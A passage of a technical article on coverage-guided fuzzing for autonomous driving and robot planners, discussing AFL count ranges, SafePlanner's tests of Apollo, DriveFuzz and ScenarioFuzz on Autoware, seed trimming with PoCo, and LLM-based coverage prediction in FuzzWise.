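| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | keep |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | keep |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | discard |

The fuzzer keeps D because a second distant car makes the loop run twice, although that car does not affect the manoeuvre. It discards E, the near miss, because E produces the same counts as C. The oracle does not save E either, because there was no collision.

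The loss matters if mutations are small. Suppose each mutation changes the gap by up to one second in either direction, with all values equally likely. Then 35% of mutations to E would give a gap below six seconds and cause a collision, while no mutation to C would. The fuzzer couldn't reach such a gap from C in several steps either, because a gap of 19 seconds adds no coverage and the fuzzer would discard that scenario too. A mutation that drew a completely new gap could still land below six seconds, but only by chance.

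AFL would then favour seeds A, B and C, but not D. A is the only seed that covers the stop branch, and B is the only one that covers the creep branch. C and D cover the same edges, but C has one fewer car and so a smaller file. For scenarios in general, AFL's score favours short drives with little traffic.

### When one test is a whole drive

In a simulation, the planner would call this function on every frame until the ego vehicle starts to cross, and the map would add up the counts from all those calls. Take a frame every 0.2 seconds. The vehicle brakes for 15 frames, creeps for ten while a car passes, and then crosses with the next car 20 seconds away. This one ordinary drive covers all six edges:

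| Edge | 2→3 | 2→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 5→4 | 4→7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times run | 15 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If the next car is 6.3 seconds away instead, the counts are identical and the fuzzer discards the drive. If the vehicle brakes for 16 frames instead of 15, the first edge moves into the range 16–31 and the fuzzer keeps the drive. Over a whole drive, count ranges partly measure how long the vehicle spends in each branch, so the fuzzer can keep a scenario because that time changed, whether or not the vehicle made a different decision there.

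Code that runs once on every frame enters the top range after 128 frames, or about 26 seconds, and the fuzzer cannot tell longer waits apart. One-byte counters also return to zero at 256, so after a drive of 51.2 seconds this code would appear never to have run. A drive four frames longer would give a count of 4 and might look new for that reason alone.

By default, AFL++ adds the overflow back to the counter so that an edge that ran never shows zero, but the count from a long drive can still land in a low range. Fioraldi and colleagues also tried stopping the counters at 255, which would suit drives better, but this made AFL perform worse overall on the ordinary programs they tested. A harness could avoid both problems by comparing and resetting the map after each frame, but it would then not measure how long the vehicle spent in a branch, and E would still look the same as C.

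Speed is the other large difference. A simulator that takes a minute per drive runs 1,440 tests a day, while a harness that calls only the planner, at 0.2 seconds per frame, runs 432,000. AFL's corpus typically grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, and 70% to 90% of them are kept because an edge's execution count fell in a new range, not because they reached a new edge. With 10,000 seeds, a day of one-minute simulations is too short to test one mutation of each.

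Several routine steps also become slow. AFL shortens a file by deleting pieces and rerunning the program to check that the coverage stays the same, which reduces the file's size by 5% to 20% on average. For a scenario, each check requires another simulation. Trimming a corpus of 1,000 scenarios with `afl-cmin` would take almost 17 hours of simulation, unless the tester had saved each scenario's coverage map. LLVM's guidance is that the code under test should be fast and as deterministic as possible, but a whole driving stack is neither.

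Some fuzzers for driving software use only part of the procedure, or measure coverage of something other than code. Kim and colleagues expanded SafePlanner's starting set with seeds that raised code coverage, but guided the search by closeness to failure. ASF, the fuzzer in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021), keeps scenarios that increase trajectory coverage.

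### Fuzzing a robot's plan

*Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Plan-Based Robotics* (Meywerk, Herdt and Drechsler, 2023) applies the full loop to a robot. The robot follows a plan, written in the planning language CPL, to sort milk, cereal and bowls onto the three boards of a shelf. It first moves everything to a table and then puts each object on the board for its type. The plan has 1,785 low-level instructions, 52 of which are branches.

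LibFuzzer supplied byte strings, and the harness turned every two bytes into an object with a type, region and position. A fast simulator then ran the plan, and the harness checked where the objects ended up. Meywerk and colleagues measured the shares of instructions executed and branch outcomes produced, along with a new measure they call action coverage.

Action coverage counts what the robot does. The same line of code can make the robot place a bowl with its left arm or a milk carton with its right, and only action coverage counts these as different. Because positions vary continuously, Meywerk and colleagues grouped similar actions into 87 buckets: 72 for placing an object, distinguished by arm, object type and target position, six for picking one up, six for moving around, and three for other actions.

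The fuzzer ran ten times with each measure as the guide, for five hours each time. All 30 runs found the same seven errors. In some, the robot failed to see an object hidden behind another one or at the back of a shelf. In the others, it put an object on the wrong board.

| Error | Average time to find it (seconds) | Runs, out of 30, that found it only after branch coverage had peaked |
|---|---|---|
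| Object that started on the table left there | 45 | 5 |
| Object placed one board too high | 57 | 10 |
| Object placed two boards too high | 102 | 6 |
| Object moved to the table left there | 109 | 6 |
| Object hidden at the shelf's back edge | 169 | 12 |
| Object placed one board too low | 714 | 25 |
| Object placed two boards too low | 2,336 | 30 |

Branch coverage reached its maximum of 97.1% after an average of 98 seconds, and instruction coverage peaked at the same time. The rest of the plan was unreachable. The runs made 94 of their 210 first discoveries after branch coverage peaked. By then, only changes in how often each branch ran could have guided a branch-based search. Action coverage took an average of 6,802 seconds to reach its maximum of 59.3%, and only two discoveries came after that.

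Meywerk and colleagues conclude that action coverage is the better sign of thorough testing. Part of its advantage is that it peaks later. Few of these errors would be left to find after any measure that kept rising for almost two hours had peaked. But the choice of measure to guide the fuzzer had no clear effect on how quickly it found errors, and they suggest that libFuzzer may not be very sensitive to this choice. They did not compare these runs with unguided ones, so the experiment shows that random variation of the objects exposes the errors, but not that coverage helped.

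### Useful seeds that trimming removes

The near miss at the stop sign has a close parallel in ordinary fuzzing. Qian, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Peeling Off the Cocoon*, wrote a small program that checks its input one letter at a time and crashes if the input begins with "hello". They gave `afl-cmin` three seeds: "abcde", "jello" and an empty string. All three fail the first check, so they have the same coverage. The tool kept only the empty string, because it is the smallest, and discarded "jello", which is one letter away from causing the crash.

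They then ran AFL++ from different seeds, 30 times each, for up to 24 hours.

| Seed | Letters that pass the checks | Runs that found the crash | Average time to the crash, in those runs (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 9 | 40,605 |
| "abcde" | 0 | 10 | 31,805 |
| "jello" | 0 | 30 | 135 |
| "hbcde" | 1 | 30 | 3,953 |
| "hecde" | 2 | 30 | 178 |
| "helle" | 4 | 30 | 126 |

A fuzzer that selects by coverage would prefer "hbcde" to "jello", although "jello" led to the crash 29 times faster.

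Qian and colleagues built a tool called PoCo to recover such seeds. It trims the corpus as usual, then switches off the checks that block the seeds and trims again. With the first letter's check off, "jello" gets further than the other two seeds, so PoCo keeps it. The tool repeats this until it finds no new seeds or checks. It must also detect which checks to leave on, because switching off some, such as a test of an array's length, can crash the program.

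Their main experiment used eight targets from a benchmark of real programs, including readers for images, audio and XML. In two hours per target, PoCo kept between 2 and 40 more seeds than `afl-cmin`. Over ten 24-hour runs per target, the resulting corpora found these numbers of distinct bugs:

| Starting corpus | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| All seeds | 40 |
| PoCo | 39 |
| `afl-cmin` plus as many random seeds as PoCo added | 38 |
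| `afl-cmin` | 37 |
| OptiMin, which trims more heavily | 35 |

Less trimming was associated with finding more bugs, but the differences were small, and adding random seeds achieved half of PoCo's gain. PoCo raised average edge coverage on seven of the eight targets, by at most 0.7%, and none of these increases was statistically significant at the 5% level. Running PoCo for 120 hours instead of two did not improve the results overall. On the database SQLite, fuzzing from the untrimmed corpus reached 18% more edges than fuzzing from the corpus trimmed by `afl-cmin`.

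These were all ordinary programs. On a planner, PoCo would have to simulate the corpus again after each round of switching off checks, and a planner without its check for a stopped vehicle would drive differently. For slow tests, a better and simpler precaution is to keep every scenario and use coverage only to decide which to mutate first. A day of one-minute simulations yields at most 1,440 scenarios, which take little space to store.

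### Predicting coverage without running the program

Predicting whether a scenario will add coverage could save time when each run is slow. *FuzzWise* (Dhulipala, Rong and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to make this kind of prediction for program inputs. GPT-4 reads a program in which the lines the corpus already covers are marked, then writes a new input. A second component, CodePilot, prompts a language model to reason through the code step by step and predict which lines the input will execute. FuzzWise keeps the input if the prediction includes an uncovered line and otherwise requests another. Once predicted coverage reaches 100%, it prompts for inputs that cause errors.

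They tested it on 50 Java and 50 Python programs, all faulty entries to programming contests, with five minutes for each. For comparison, they ran versions of AFL for the two languages from five random seeds and trimmed the result.

| | Average seeds | Average line coverage | Average errors triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, AFL | 19 | 80% | 1 |
| Java, FuzzWise | 12 | 78% | 2 |
| Python, AFL | 19 | 25% | 1 |
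| Python, FuzzWise | 11 | 65% | 3 |

Five minutes of ordinary fuzzing on the Java programs found an average of two errors and reached 89% coverage when started from FuzzWise's seeds, compared with one error and 80% when started from AFL's own seeds.

It is unclear how much of this comes from predicting coverage, because Dhulipala and colleagues did not test FuzzWise without the predictor. On the Java programs, FuzzWise triggered more errors with slightly less coverage. They also tested a version in which the model was asked only for coverage throughout. The full version found at least as many errors as that one in 40 of 50 Python programs, so asking directly for errors probably accounts for some of the gain.

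Like PoCo, FuzzWise has been tried only on ordinary programs, and the ones it was tried on were small. Dhulipala and colleagues report that it can handle about 150 lines, and that its predictions get worse when the code calls unfamiliar libraries. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models could probably handle much longer programs. Correct predictions could also save far more time for a planner, because each would avoid a minute of simulation instead of a fraction of a second. But predicting the coverage of a drive requires predicting the drive itself, because the branches the planner takes in one frame depend on where its earlier trajectories have put the vehicle.

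## Building test scenarios from the planner's own states

A tester who can read the planner's code can identify the driving situations the planner handles differently and build scenarios for each, instead of waiting for random mutations to produce them. Kim and colleagues took this approach when they built SafePlanner to test Apollo 7.0.

### Reading the transitions from the code

Apollo's planner has 14 scenes, and its code limits which scenes can follow which. After a left turn at a traffic light, for example, the planner can return to lane following, but it cannot go directly to the stop-sign scene. Kim and colleagues extracted 80 possible transitions from the code, counting a scene that continues as a transition to itself.

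They could test only 30 of these. Developers make Apollo's detailed map by annotating the simulator's map, and the annotations for several scenes were missing. This ruled out yield signs, valet parking, dead ends and rejoining the road after parking. Pulling over at the destination and all-way stop signs would have required changes to Apollo's settings, so Kim and colleagues left those out too. Eight scenes remained:

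| Current scene | Scenes that can come next | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | All eight | 8 |
| Five intersection scenes (straight on, left or right at traffic lights; stop sign; no lights or signs) | The same scene, lane following, emergency pull-over, emergency stop | 20 |
| Emergency pull-over | The same scene | 1 |
| Emergency stop | The same scene | 1 |

The scene stays the same in eight of the 30 transitions, so the tests include 22 changes of scene. Covering all 30 does not guarantee high code coverage, because the planner can make the same transition through many different branches of the code that computes the trajectory.

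### Adding one other vehicle

A transition determines the kind of road and route but not the traffic. SafePlanner adds one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction as the ego vehicle. It starts in one of eight positions around the ego vehicle and performs one of nine manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre combines a movement (cutting in, moving out of the lane or staying in its lane) with a steady speed, acceleration or braking. The scheme follows ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving.

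Eight positions and nine manoeuvres give 72 combinations. Kim and colleagues dropped those that pose little threat, such as a vehicle braking behind the ego vehicle. This left 32, four for each position. A vehicle directly ahead, for instance, can stay in the lane or leave it, either at a steady speed or while braking.

The scheme has no pedestrians, oncoming cars or crossing traffic, so SafePlanner reaches Apollo's scene for unprotected left turns without the oncoming cars that make them difficult.

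Pairing each of the 30 transitions with each of the 32 behaviours would give 960 seeds, but some combinations are impossible, for example where the road has no lane to the left of the ego vehicle. SafePlanner had 712 seeds. For each transition, Kim and colleagues chose the ego vehicle's starting state and destination at random.

They then ran tests, looked at the results and added seeds that increased code coverage. Unlike in AFL, coverage affected only the starting set, not later selection. They do not report how many seeds they added this way or how much coverage those seeds contributed.

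### A score for the driving

SafePlanner searches from each seed separately, keeping the route fixed and mutating the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and initial speed. The initial speed ranges from zero to the road's limit of 11.18 metres a second. Speed matters because the ego vehicle tends to yield to a fast car that cuts in, but may overtake a slow one. The 712 seeds led to 20,635 tests, an average of 29 per seed.

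Like the earlier fuzzer DriveFuzz, SafePlanner scores how well the ego vehicle drives, and it uses this score to choose the parents of each new generation:

score = ω₀ · D + ω₁ · L + ω₂ · Θ

D is the distance between the two vehicles, L is the ego vehicle's distance from the centre of its target lane, and Θ is the angle between its heading and the lane. Each is an average over all frames of the drive, so for a drive of T frames:

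D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

Kim and colleagues do not give the values or signs of the weights ω₀, ω₁ and ω₂. If a high score is meant to indicate danger, ω₀ has to be negative, because a smaller distance is more dangerous. They tuned the weights by experiment to balance sufficient coverage against computing time, so coverage may have indirectly influenced the search. But the formula contains no coverage term, so a scenario gets no credit for executing a branch for the first time, and one that executes no new code can still become a parent.

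This helps with cases like the earlier near miss at the stop sign, which AFL's rule discards because it adds no coverage. But averaging can hide a brief near miss. Suppose the ego vehicle stays in the centre of its lane during two 30-second drives. In one, the other car is always 20 metres away. In the other, it is 40 metres away for 25 seconds and then one metre away for five seconds. The average distances are 20 and 33.5 metres, so the score ranks the harmless drive as more dangerous. Using the smallest distance in each drive would rank them correctly.

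The score is also a poor indicator of whether a vehicle has stopped for no good reason. If the vehicle is stopped in the centre of its lane, pointing straight ahead, L and Θ are small, and D depends only on the other car's position.

### What the tests found

SafePlanner's oracles flagged 520 of the 20,635 tests (2.5%) as failures. Kim and colleagues grouped the failures by the oracle's output, the states of the two vehicles, the scenes at the start and end of the test, and the planner's error messages and internal decisions. This gave 156 distinct cases, which they manually traced to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

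| Error type | Root cause | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Failed turn at an intersection, without rerouting | 88 |
| Optimization | Stuck or collided while borrowing a neighbouring lane | 68 |
| Optimization | Stuck in the stop-sign scene | 25 |
| Optimization | Collided with a car cutting in | 20 |
| Optimization | Stuck during a left turn at traffic lights | 3 |
| Optimization | Collided with a stopped car | 2 |
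| Configuration | Emergency pull-over position kept changing | 65 |
| Configuration | Stuck or collided while edging around an obstacle | 23 |
| Configuration and optimization | Stuck in an intersection turn after rerouting | 50 |
| Configuration and design | Stuck at a stop sign after rerouting | 48 |
| Design | Emergency stop failed | 54 |
| Insufficient implementation | Stuck behind a stopped vehicle | 30 |
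| Insufficient implementation | Emergency pull-over failed at an intersection | 25 |
| Insufficient implementation | Obstacle blocked an emergency pull-over | 13 |
| Insufficient implementation | Destination not reached | 6 |

Optimization errors are in the algorithms that compute the path, configuration errors are in the values of settings, and design errors are in the logic, such as a wrong condition. Insufficient implementation means a function is missing or incomplete. At most 113 of the 520 failures were collisions. In the rest, the vehicle got stuck or failed its mission.

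Kim and colleagues patched the four causes that involve configuration. The targeted failures disappeared, and they saw no side effects, although after one patch the vehicle changed lanes so slowly that it still did not reach its destination in time. The successful patches are good evidence that they identified these four causes correctly. For the other 11 causes, the only evidence is manual analysis.

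### What the coverage figures count

SafePlanner covered 83.63% of functions and 63.22% of decision outcomes in the parts of the planner that Kim and colleagues set out to test. They counted only the code that chooses scenes and the modules for scenes, stages and trajectory tasks. They excluded the planner's many helper classes, unreachable code and untested scenes. Including the scenes for parking and yield signs would probably lower the figures.

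Most of the decision outcomes they missed were for unusual conditions such as failed initialization and system errors. They also missed every decision specific to the creeping stage of right turns at traffic lights. The planner skips this stage if the vehicle exceeds a certain speed as it moves off after stopping, and with the vehicle settings in these tests, it always did.

More scenarios of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the settings were the cause. But the coverage report did reveal that the vehicle skipped the creeping stage. No oracle reports this as a failure, because the vehicle can still complete its turn without a collision. The tester then has to decide whether the speed limit for creeping is wrong, the vehicle's settings are unrealistic, or the stage is unnecessary for this vehicle.

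The creeping stage also shows how hard it is to decide which code to count when measuring coverage. Kim and colleagues excluded code that needs different settings, but they reported this stage as uncovered even though it needs different settings too. Excluding it would have raised decision coverage without any more tests.

They conclude that their scenarios were diverse enough and that the remaining gaps came mainly from edge cases and settings. This is plausible for the code they counted, but some of the missing outcomes may well require pedestrians or crossing traffic, which the tests did not include.

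### Which root causes coverage could point to

Coverage of existing code cannot reveal the four causes that Kim and colleagues classify as insufficient implementation. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) explains this with a function that can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success. The calling program handles the fatal error and treats any other result as success. Two tests, one with a fatal error and one with success, reach 100% coverage. Only a test with a recoverable error exposes the bug, but it looks redundant because it adds no coverage.

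Apollo has a similar gap when the ego vehicle stops behind a stationary car near an intersection, where the planner forbids lane changes. According to Apollo's documentation, a vehicle that has been stationary for a long time should find a new route and leave, but the planner has no code for this. It applies the same rule against lane changes however long the vehicle waits, so a longer wait reaches no new branch. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in coding, design and requirements. Apollo's is a coding omission, because the documentation describes the intended behaviour. A tester could find it by comparing the documentation with the code, or by using an oracle that flags vehicles that never move again, as SafePlanner did.

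Optimization errors are also hard to detect from coverage, because the code that weighs comfort against braking may execute the same lines whether it chooses a good trajectory or a bad one. In one collision, the ego vehicle reliably detected a stopped car from about 20 metres away. Its maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 6.5 metres, but the path optimizer prevented it from braking that hard. Braking evenly at a third of the maximum would still have stopped it within the 20 metres. The code for stopping behind a car ran, but the trajectory it produced braked too gently or too late.

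A wrong setting can sometimes leave a trace in coverage. In one group of failures, the ego vehicle started in the rightmost lane and had to reach the leftmost. Apollo's planner considers a lane change feasible only if the distance *d* between the centres of the two lanes satisfies this condition:

d < w₁/2 + w₂/2 + 0.3

Here w₁ and w₂ are the lane widths in metres. Both lanes were 3.5 metres wide, so the limit was 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, eight centimetres over the limit, so the planner rejected the lane change. It did not alert the driver, and the vehicle later stopped during a turn.

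If every earlier scenario had satisfied the condition, this one would have been the first to make it false, and a coverage-guided fuzzer would have kept it. But the fuzzer would also have kept a scenario in which the planner was right to refuse because the lanes were ten metres apart. Once either scenario had made the condition false, the other would add no coverage of this condition. Coverage can draw attention to the check, but it cannot show that 0.3 is the wrong number.

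### A deadlock at a stop sign

The stop-sign failure after rerouting shows how a wrong condition can go undetected even with full decision coverage. Apollo stops at a sign by placing a virtual wall in front of the vehicle. Only the stop-sign scene has the code that lets the planner ignore the wall and drive on after the required stop.

In the failing tests, the ego vehicle had to change lanes and then turn right at an intersection with a stop sign. The lane change failed, so Apollo computed a new route, which cleared the planner's history and made it choose the scene again. That choice depends on where the front of the vehicle is relative to the stop sign. The front had already crossed the stop line, so the planner chose lane following. The lane-following scene could not remove the wall, so the vehicle never moved again.

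In simplified form, the condition works like this:

| Moment | Front past the line? | Wall still active? | Scene chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the sign | No | Yes | Stop sign | The vehicle stops, then drives on |
| Leaving the intersection | Yes | No | Lane following | The vehicle drives on |
| Rerouting just past the line | Yes | Yes | Lane following | The vehicle is stuck |

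An ordinary drive past a stop sign includes both the approach and the exit, so it produces both outcomes of the condition. Rerouting just past the line adds neither a new outcome nor a new scene transition, because the ordinary drive also goes from the stop-sign scene to lane following. A tester would have to track the combination of the vehicle's position and the state of the wall to distinguish this case.

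Coverage could still bring a fuzzer closer to the failure. The first scenario that causes any rerouting probably executes new code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would keep it, and a mutation of that scenario might cause rerouting at the wrong moment. Emergency stops and pull-overs account for 157 of the 520 failures, and a coverage report would show that a test suite without emergencies never enters those scenes. SafePlanner did not need coverage to find them, because its list of transitions already included both.

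### The nine-hour comparison

Kim and colleagues compared SafePlanner with three reduced versions, running each for nine hours. One version replaced the constructed seeds with random scenarios, one removed the score-guided search, and one did both. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Version | Constructed seeds | Score-guided search | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
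| SafePlanner | yes | yes | 10 |
| Search only | no | yes | 7 |
| Seeds only | yes | no | 7 |
| Random | no | no | 4 |

The constructed seeds and the score each seem to add about three bugs. The random version found nothing new after three hours, while SafePlanner kept finding bugs until about the seventh hour. The version with seeds but no score was still finding new bugs after SafePlanner had stopped, so a longer comparison might have narrowed the gap.

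These differences are small, and Kim and colleagues report only one count per version. Since Huai and colleagues found that many collisions in Apollo do not recur on every rerun, a second nine-hour run could well find a different number of bugs. The sample of seeds may also have been small. If each simulation took 35 to 138 seconds, as in Huai and colleagues' experiments, one simulator could run about 235 to 925 tests in nine hours. At 29 tests per seed, those tests would cover at most 32 of the 712 seeds, so the result could depend heavily on which seeds came first.

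The comparison also cannot show what coverage contributed. It counts bugs but does not report the coverage of any version, so it is unknown whether the random scenarios executed less of the planner. The versions without constructed seeds left out both the seeds built from transitions and those added for coverage, so the seeds built from transitions could account for all the extra bugs.

A direct test would run SafePlanner with and without the seeds added for coverage, several times each and for the same length of time, and report both bugs and coverage. A third version that also kept mutated scenarios that reached new code would show whether coverage is more useful for choosing the initial seeds or for guiding the search from them.

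## Why coverage levels off while the driving keeps changing

Much of the case against code coverage as a guide for testing driving software comes from one six-hour experiment. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, tested Autoware with their fuzzer DriveFuzz and used gcov to record how much of Autoware's code ran. Coverage soon levelled off at about 32%. The ego vehicle then drove through other parts of the map, collided and broke speed limits, while coverage stayed almost flat.

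### The plateau at 32%

DriveFuzz runs the whole driving stack in the simulator CARLA. It starts from 40 seed routes on CARLA's maps, eight each for urban streets, highways, interchanges, intersections and roundabouts. In each cycle the fuzzer adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle, tries several variations, and carries the most promising one into the next cycle, so the scenarios get busier as the search goes on.

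Kim, Jeon and colleagues attribute the plateau to how a driving stack is built. It consists of many small programs that run in loops, keep track of a state and send each other messages. Their next actions depend mostly on the data in those messages, and much less on which branches of the code run. An ordinary file reader, by contrast, processes one input from start to finish, and an unusual file often makes it run code that is rarely used.

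A bug that DriveFuzz found in Autoware fits this explanation. At the bottom of a steep hill, the car's lidar points at the flat road ahead, and the perception system reports the road as an obstacle. The planner stops the car, which never moves again. The planner presumably runs the same code as it would for a lorry blocking the way, because the mistake is in the data it receives.

However, the 32% figure covers all of Autoware, and much of the code that never ran had nothing to do with driving decisions, such as visualization, the graphical user interface and unused modules like alternative controllers. If the planner made up a tenth of the code, raising its coverage from 50% to 70% would add only two percentage points to the total. Kim, Jeon and colleagues do not report the planner's coverage separately or say whether they counted lines or branches. Decision coverage of the planner alone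 might have kept rising for much longer.

Six hours is also a short time for a fuzzer this slow. DriveFuzz averages 150 seconds per run, so one simulator completes 144 runs in six hours, and the four that Kim, Jeon and colleagues could operate in parallel complete 576. Reaching some branches of a planner may take thousands of scenarios.

DriveFuzz also didn't use coverage to guide its search. It chose scenarios by how badly the vehicle drove, so it didn't give a scenario extra mutations for reaching a new part of the planner. The experiment therefore can't show how far a coverage-guided search would have got, but it does show that a tester who stopped when Autoware's total coverage levelled off would have missed collisions.

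### Rewarding reckless driving

DriveFuzz's own guidance signal is a driving-quality score:

score = −(ha + hb + ht + os + us + c / md)

The first five terms count simulation steps in which the vehicle drove roughly:

| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| ha | Accelerating at 0.6 g or more, about 5.9 metres per second squared |
| hb | Braking at 0.6 g or more |
| ht | Turning hard, with a high sideways speed for the steering angle |
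| os | Oversteer: the rear tyres lose grip and the vehicle turns more than it was steered |
| us | Understeer: the front tyres lose grip and the vehicle turns less than it was steered |

The last term depends on md, the smallest distance in metres between the ego vehicle and any other road user during the drive. The tester sets the coefficient c. A lower score means worse driving. If no scenario in a cycle fails, DriveFuzz continues from the lowest-scoring one. The choice of events is based on US accident reports, which attribute 52% of fatal accidents with known causes to reckless or clumsy driving. Some car insurers use similar events to set their rates.

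With c = 1, a calm drive that never comes within ten metres of another car scores −0.1. A drive with three steps of hard braking and a closest approach of half a metre scores −5. Using the smallest distance captures brief near misses that SafePlanner's averages can hide. But in this example, three steps of hard braking count for more than passing half a metre from another car, and a vehicle that stands still adds almost nothing to the score.

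Kim, Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that smooth driving can be wrong. If someone painted a false curved lane on a straight road, the vehicle might follow it smoothly onto the pavement and still get a good score. The search can also keep finding one kind of bad driving and miss others.

In a week, DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them new. Three of the new ones were in CARLA itself. The rest were in Autoware and in Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA:

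| Part of the stack | New bugs in Autoware | New bugs in Behavior Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 |
| Perception | 6 | 2 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 2 |

Kim, Jeon and colleagues attribute 12 of the 17 planning bugs to faulty logic and five to missing features. Coverage might have helped find some of the logic errors. For example, Behavior Agent's planner treats a stop sign as a red light and waits for it to turn green. Any scenario that reaches the stop-sign code exposes this bug, and a coverage report would show whether that code had been reached.

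Kim, Jeon and colleagues tested the score by fuzzing Autoware in three six-hour runs with it and three without it. The runs with the score found 19 failures on average, compared with 10 for those without it. But all the failures found with the score came from the same three bugs, and every run began from a seed that had already revealed one of them. The experiment shows that the score produces more failures when fuzzing starts from such a seed. It provides little evidence of how many different defects the score finds, and none of how the score compares with coverage, because no version was guided by coverage.

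### A fuzzer that reported higher coverage

In *Dance of the ADS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) drew a more favourable conclusion about coverage from a similar set-up. They measured line coverage separately for Autoware's perception, planning and control modules, and for planning and control in Behavior Agent and Basic Agent, another simple driving program. Their fuzzer, ScenarioFuzz, covered more code than DriveFuzz, and they took high coverage as a sign that a system had run in diverse environments.

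ScenarioFuzz builds its seeds from the map's road network, which gives valid starting positions and paths for all the vehicles and pedestrians. For each seed it generates 100 mutated scenarios at a time. A neural network trained on earlier results predicts which of them will cause a failure, and the fuzzer simulates up to three of the most promising. Wang, Li and colleagues repeated each test five times and reported these averages:

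| System | Fuzzer | Seconds per scenario | Scenarios run | Failures | Failures per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | DriveFuzz | 393 | 61 | 32 | 52 |
| Autoware | ScenarioFuzz | 278 | 72 | 38 | 53 |
| Basic Agent | DriveFuzz | 233 | 95 | 34 | 36 |
| Basic Agent | ScenarioFuzz | 64 | 298 | 90 | 30 |
| Behavior Agent | DriveFuzz | 247 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Behavior Agent | ScenarioFuzz | 44 | 346 | 120 | 35 |

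The last column, calculated from the two before it, suggests that ScenarioFuzz found more failures mostly because it was faster and so ran more scenarios. On the two simple agents, a smaller share of its scenarios failed. Running three times as many scenarios would probably raise coverage too, even if each scenario were no more varied.

Wang, Li and colleagues give another reason for the difference in coverage. DriveFuzz places other road users at random, sometimes in impossible positions or with destinations they can't reach. Many of its drives on the simple agents ended early, before the planning and control code had done much. When they gave DriveFuzz the seeds from ScenarioFuzz, failures on Basic Agent rose from 34 to 75.

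So the lower coverage was a useful sign that some scenarios were broken, but higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean more diverse driving. In the earlier stop-sign example, a single ordinary drive covered every edge of the function, so driving past a thousand different stop signs would have given the same coverage. Low coverage of a planner is therefore stronger evidence that the tests are missing something than high coverage is that they are complete.

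### How driving can change without new coverage

Coverage levels off partly because a single branch handles a whole range of speeds. Suppose a planner starts braking when the vehicle is 20 metres from a stationary car. It calculates the required deceleration as v²/40, where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second. The brakes can provide at most 6 metres per second squared.

| Speed (m/s) | Deceleration needed (m/s²) | Result |
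|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | A gentle stop |
| 10 | 2.5 | A firm stop |
| 15 | 5.6 | An emergency stop, just in time |
| 16 | 6.4 | A collision at 4 metres per second |

All four drives take the same branches, so a fuzzer guided by branch coverage would keep only the first one it tried, as with the near miss at the stop sign.

DriveFuzz found a real case with a similarly narrow margin. When Autoware turned at an intersection partly blocked by an obstacle, its perception and planning modules both treated the ego vehicle as a point with no width, and the edge of the bumper hit the obstacle. In follow-up tests, the collision happened when the obstacle was between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the vehicle's starting position, a window of 66 centimetres. No branch in the code deals with the vehicle's width.

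Optimizers take this further, because they replace many separate rules with one calculation. Suppose an optimizer has to steer past a parked car. It chooses a sideways shift y from the centre of the lane, and d is the shift that would leave a comfortable gap of 0.8 metres. It minimizes this cost:

cost = y² + (y − d)²

The first part penalizes leaving the centre of the lane, and the second penalizes passing too close. The best shift is always y = d/2. If the parked car is mostly off the road and d is 1 metre, the vehicle shifts by 0.5 metres and passes with a gap of 0.3 metres. If d is 2 metres, the code runs identically and the vehicle shifts by 1 metre, but it needs 1.2 metres to avoid contact, so it scrapes the car.

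A real optimizer usually repeats its calculation until the answer settles, so AFL's count ranges might separate the two cases. But the number of repetitions mainly reflects how hard the optimization problem is to solve, which may have little to do with danger. This is one reason to look at the optimizer's cost weights instead of which lines of its code run.

The order and timing of events also matter. Suppose a planner has three states: following a lane, changing lanes and yielding. It has at most nine transitions, including those from a state to itself, and a few busy drives could cover them all. But a drive with ten decisions can follow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences. Having a pedestrian step out after a lane change is a routine test, but having one step out halfway through may not be, even if earlier drives have covered both the lane-change and yielding code.

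The numbers grow faster when several modules each have their own state. Five modules with four states each have 20 states for tests to cover, but those states can combine in up to 4⁵ = 1,024 ways across the stack. Some combinations may be impossible and many will be harmless, but Apollo's deadlock at the stop sign came from a combination in which the vehicle had crossed the line while the virtual wall was still in place.

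Settings, by contrast, hold coverage down by preventing some code from running however much the driving varies. Examples are the alternative controllers in Autoware and the creeping stage that SafePlanner never reached. Other modules can also keep planner code from running. In CARLA, Autoware detected traffic lights but failed to label them correctly, so it could not respond to them, and any planner code for stopping at a red light probably could not run. Fixing the labels might raise coverage here, but adding more scenarios would not.

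A tester can separate these causes by examining the uncovered code. If it belongs to switched-off modules, the tester can learn little about the scenarios from the plateau and should exclude that code or change the settings. If nearly all the reachable code has run, the fuzzer can distinguish one drive from another only with a different guidance signal. Other uncovered code depends on conditions whose results a scenario could change but none has yet, such as a check on the distance between two lanes. For these conditions, a measure of how close each scenario came to changing the result could help guide the fuzzer.

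### Planners that are neural networks

A neural planner runs nearly the same code for every input, so its coverage can level off after the first input. The planner's network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Computing an output this way is called a forward pass.

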